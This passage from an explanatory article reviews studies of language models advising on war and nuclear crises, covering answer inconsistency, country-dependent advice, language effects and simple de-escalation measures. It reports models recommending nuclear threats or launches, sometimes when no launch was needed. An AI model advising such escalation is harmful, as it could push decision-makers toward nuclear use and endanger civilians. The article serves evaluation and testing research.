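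That looks much more restrained than the play in Payne's tournament, but the benchmark asks single questions, so no opponent responds to a threat. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves, which included threats as well as strikes. An adviser that recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of crises could therefore lead to escalation that the benchmark can't record.

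The models often changed their minds when they got the same question again. The table covers the escalation prompts.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

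For about one prompt in four, whether a leader got a nuclear recommendation depended on which of the five runs the leader saw. DeepSeek was among the models that gave nuclear answers most often, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones.

Some disagreement is reasonable, since experts would disagree about many of these dilemmas too. But a single adviser that changes its advice from one day to the next, with no new information, seems to have no settled view, and a user who asks only once won't notice. Consistency doesn't make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

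### Advice for Pyongyang and advice for Washington

Changing only the country named in the scenario had a large effect on how often the models recommended nuclear options. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31% when the prompt named North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible had less effect, adding at most 8 percentage points for any model.

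An earlier benchmark seems to show the opposite. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven older models on 400 scenarios about foreign policy in general. In crises where the only choice was whether to use force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern was similar when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared.

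The two results are compatible if models recommend what each country has a reputation for doing. The United States has often used conventional force abroad, and North Korea is known for nuclear threats. In a small follow-up to the nuclear benchmark, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan's actual strategy includes threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences bias, because different advice for different states may be sensible.

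The prompts asked what the state should do, but a model that recommends a nuclear threat three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States may be predicting what North Korea would do. The prediction could be quite good, but it is odd advice, since having made many nuclear threats before doesn't make another one wiser. A user in Pyongyang and one in Washington could describe the same crisis and get different advice because of their countries' reputations.

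### Does any of this come from the training text?

None of these studies varied the training text, so explanations based on it are conjectures. Rivera and colleagues suggest that international relations scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than how they de-escalate, and that models pick up this emphasis, but they say this needs testing. Payne points to the large Cold War literature in which strategists treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Fiction often depicts open conflict, which could have a similar effect. Reporting bias might explain the results for North Korea, because the international press covers its threats more than its quiet months. These explanations are all plausible, but they predict roughly the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the war games which are correct.

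The evidence about post-training is somewhat better. In Rivera's game without an initial attack, 7% of the GPT-4 base model's actions were nuclear strikes, while the post-trained assistant made none. The base model once explained a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." That sounds more like an internet comment than a strategist's reasoning, and a base model imitates both because it is trained to predict text.

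The comparison is imperfect, however, because the base model got a shorter history of the game and base models are bad at following instructions. A player who chose at random from the 27 actions would pick any particular one 3.7% of the time, so some of the strikes may have been little more than noise. The result suggests that post-training made GPT-4 more careful, but it doesn't show that the model learned to favour nuclear war from its pretraining text.

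Payne thinks post-training explains GPT-5.2's restraint as well, since human raters reward models for avoiding harm. On this view, training gave the model a high threshold for escalating, and the deadline pushed it past that threshold. Outsiders can't check this without access to OpenAI's training process.

The closest test so far of the influence of text is an experiment with languages. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) set up a fictional contest between two nations, Alpha and Beta, over a resource called oranium. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model advises Alpha in the last one. A launch destroys Beta and wins the contest at once, with no risk of retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality.

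In one version, Alpha is already far ahead and doesn't need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of its 30 runs in English, but never in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. When the two nations were level, Claude Sonnet's launch rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. When launching was Alpha's only way to win, its rate was similar in both languages (97% in English and 90% in Japanese).

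Touchent then separated the prompt language from the reasoning language by telling the model which of the two languages to reason in. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet launched when Alpha was far ahead.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more. The fall from 93% to 37% happened when only the name of the language in the English prompt changed. This also addresses a possible flaw in the main experiment, where a Claude model had translated the prompts and might have softened them.

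Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects the memory of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japanese has a prefix for things exposed to the bombs, and Japanese Wikipedia has articles, with no English counterparts, on the pianos and streetcars that survived them. The Japanese name of Hiroshima appeared only once in over 8,600 pieces of reasoning, but a model reasoning in Japanese might draw on such associations without mentioning them.

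The French results weaken the idea that Japan's history with the bomb explains the restraint in Japanese. Claude Sonnet also never launched in French when Alpha was far ahead, and French speakers have no comparable history. Gemini Pro, however, launched every time in French. The restraint may instead come from reasoning outside English, or from how each company trained its model to behave in each language. Five of the nine models showed no such restraint in Japanese, including GPT-5.2, which launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario. But GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the nuclear benchmark, where using a nuclear weapon wasn't a way to win without consequences.

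Researchers could test the conjecture properly by training two models on text that differs only in whether it includes Japanese writing about the bombings, then having both play Alpha.

### Making a model less warlike

Users can change a model's settings and prompt, though not its training text. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera's game with a small open model from Mistral and tried two simple measures to limit escalation.

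The first was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A model gives each possible next token a raw score z, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 60% chance of holding back, a 30% chance of making a threat and a 10% chance of attacking. (These numbers are invented, and the example treats each action as a single token.) Lowering the temperature favours the action that was already most likely, so at 0.5 the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%.

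The second measure added a few dozen words to a prompt of about 1,800. One version summarised research on how conflicts escalate. Another asked the model to write privately about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others, and a third asked it to write about ways to de-escalate.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
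| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Writing about goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Writing about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The reductions are large for such simple measures, and the de-escalation prompt eliminated nuclear strikes. But the study covers one small model, with ten games for each change. The researchers also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that surrendered everything it was supposed to defend would score well. Even with the best measures, nations were still escalating by the last day, when they scored about 6.5 instead of 11.1.

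The same measures may not make another model less aggressive. Lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most likely action is peaceful. If the invented model above had a 50% probability of attacking, 30% of making a threat and 20% of holding back, a temperature of 0.5 would have raised the probability of attack to 66%. Extra sentences can also make a model more aggressive. In Touchent's experiment, an instruction to reason in English, unrelated to strategy, raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%.

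The de-escalation prompt more or less reveals which answer the user wants, which further weakens it as a safeguard. Someone who wanted a pretext for war could presumably ask the model to write about the benefits of striking first.

### Testing an adviser before trusting it

Because small changes have large effects, a test with one prompt, one run and one country is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. The most basic precaution is to repeat the runs. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of its answers to a question, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five runs will all miss it. A tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The five runs in the nuclear benchmark are enough to show that the models are unstable overall, but too few to rule out such a recommendation on any particular question.

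Testers should also shuffle the options, since models can choose an option because of its position in the list. Jensen and colleagues did this for every run. In the escalation scenarios, models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time, so the order mattered little. In the arms-control scenarios, which had only two options, Llama picked the second one 65% of the time. If "cooperate" had always come second, Llama would have appeared to favour arms control because of the order of the options.

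Varying the country matters for the same reason. The average rate of nuclear recommendations would have been 10% in a test that named only the United States and 31% in one that named only North Korea, so neither figure can be taken as the model's general tendency.

A fixed list of answers can leave out the sensible one. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts and let the models write their own proposals. The models chose this option 19% of the time in the escalation scenarios. In arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation every time. GLM had refused to cooperate in 72% of its original answers about arms control, but some of those refusals may only reflect the lack of an option to cooperate conditionally.

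These precautions don't show whether a model's choices resemble people's, because the researchers haven't yet given the 151 scenarios to human experts. They point out that they would need many experts, because experts disagree sharply. The comparison would then be between two distributions of answers, as it was for the council's street plan. Even if a model recommended nuclear threats as often as the experts do on average, it might recommend them in the wrong crises.
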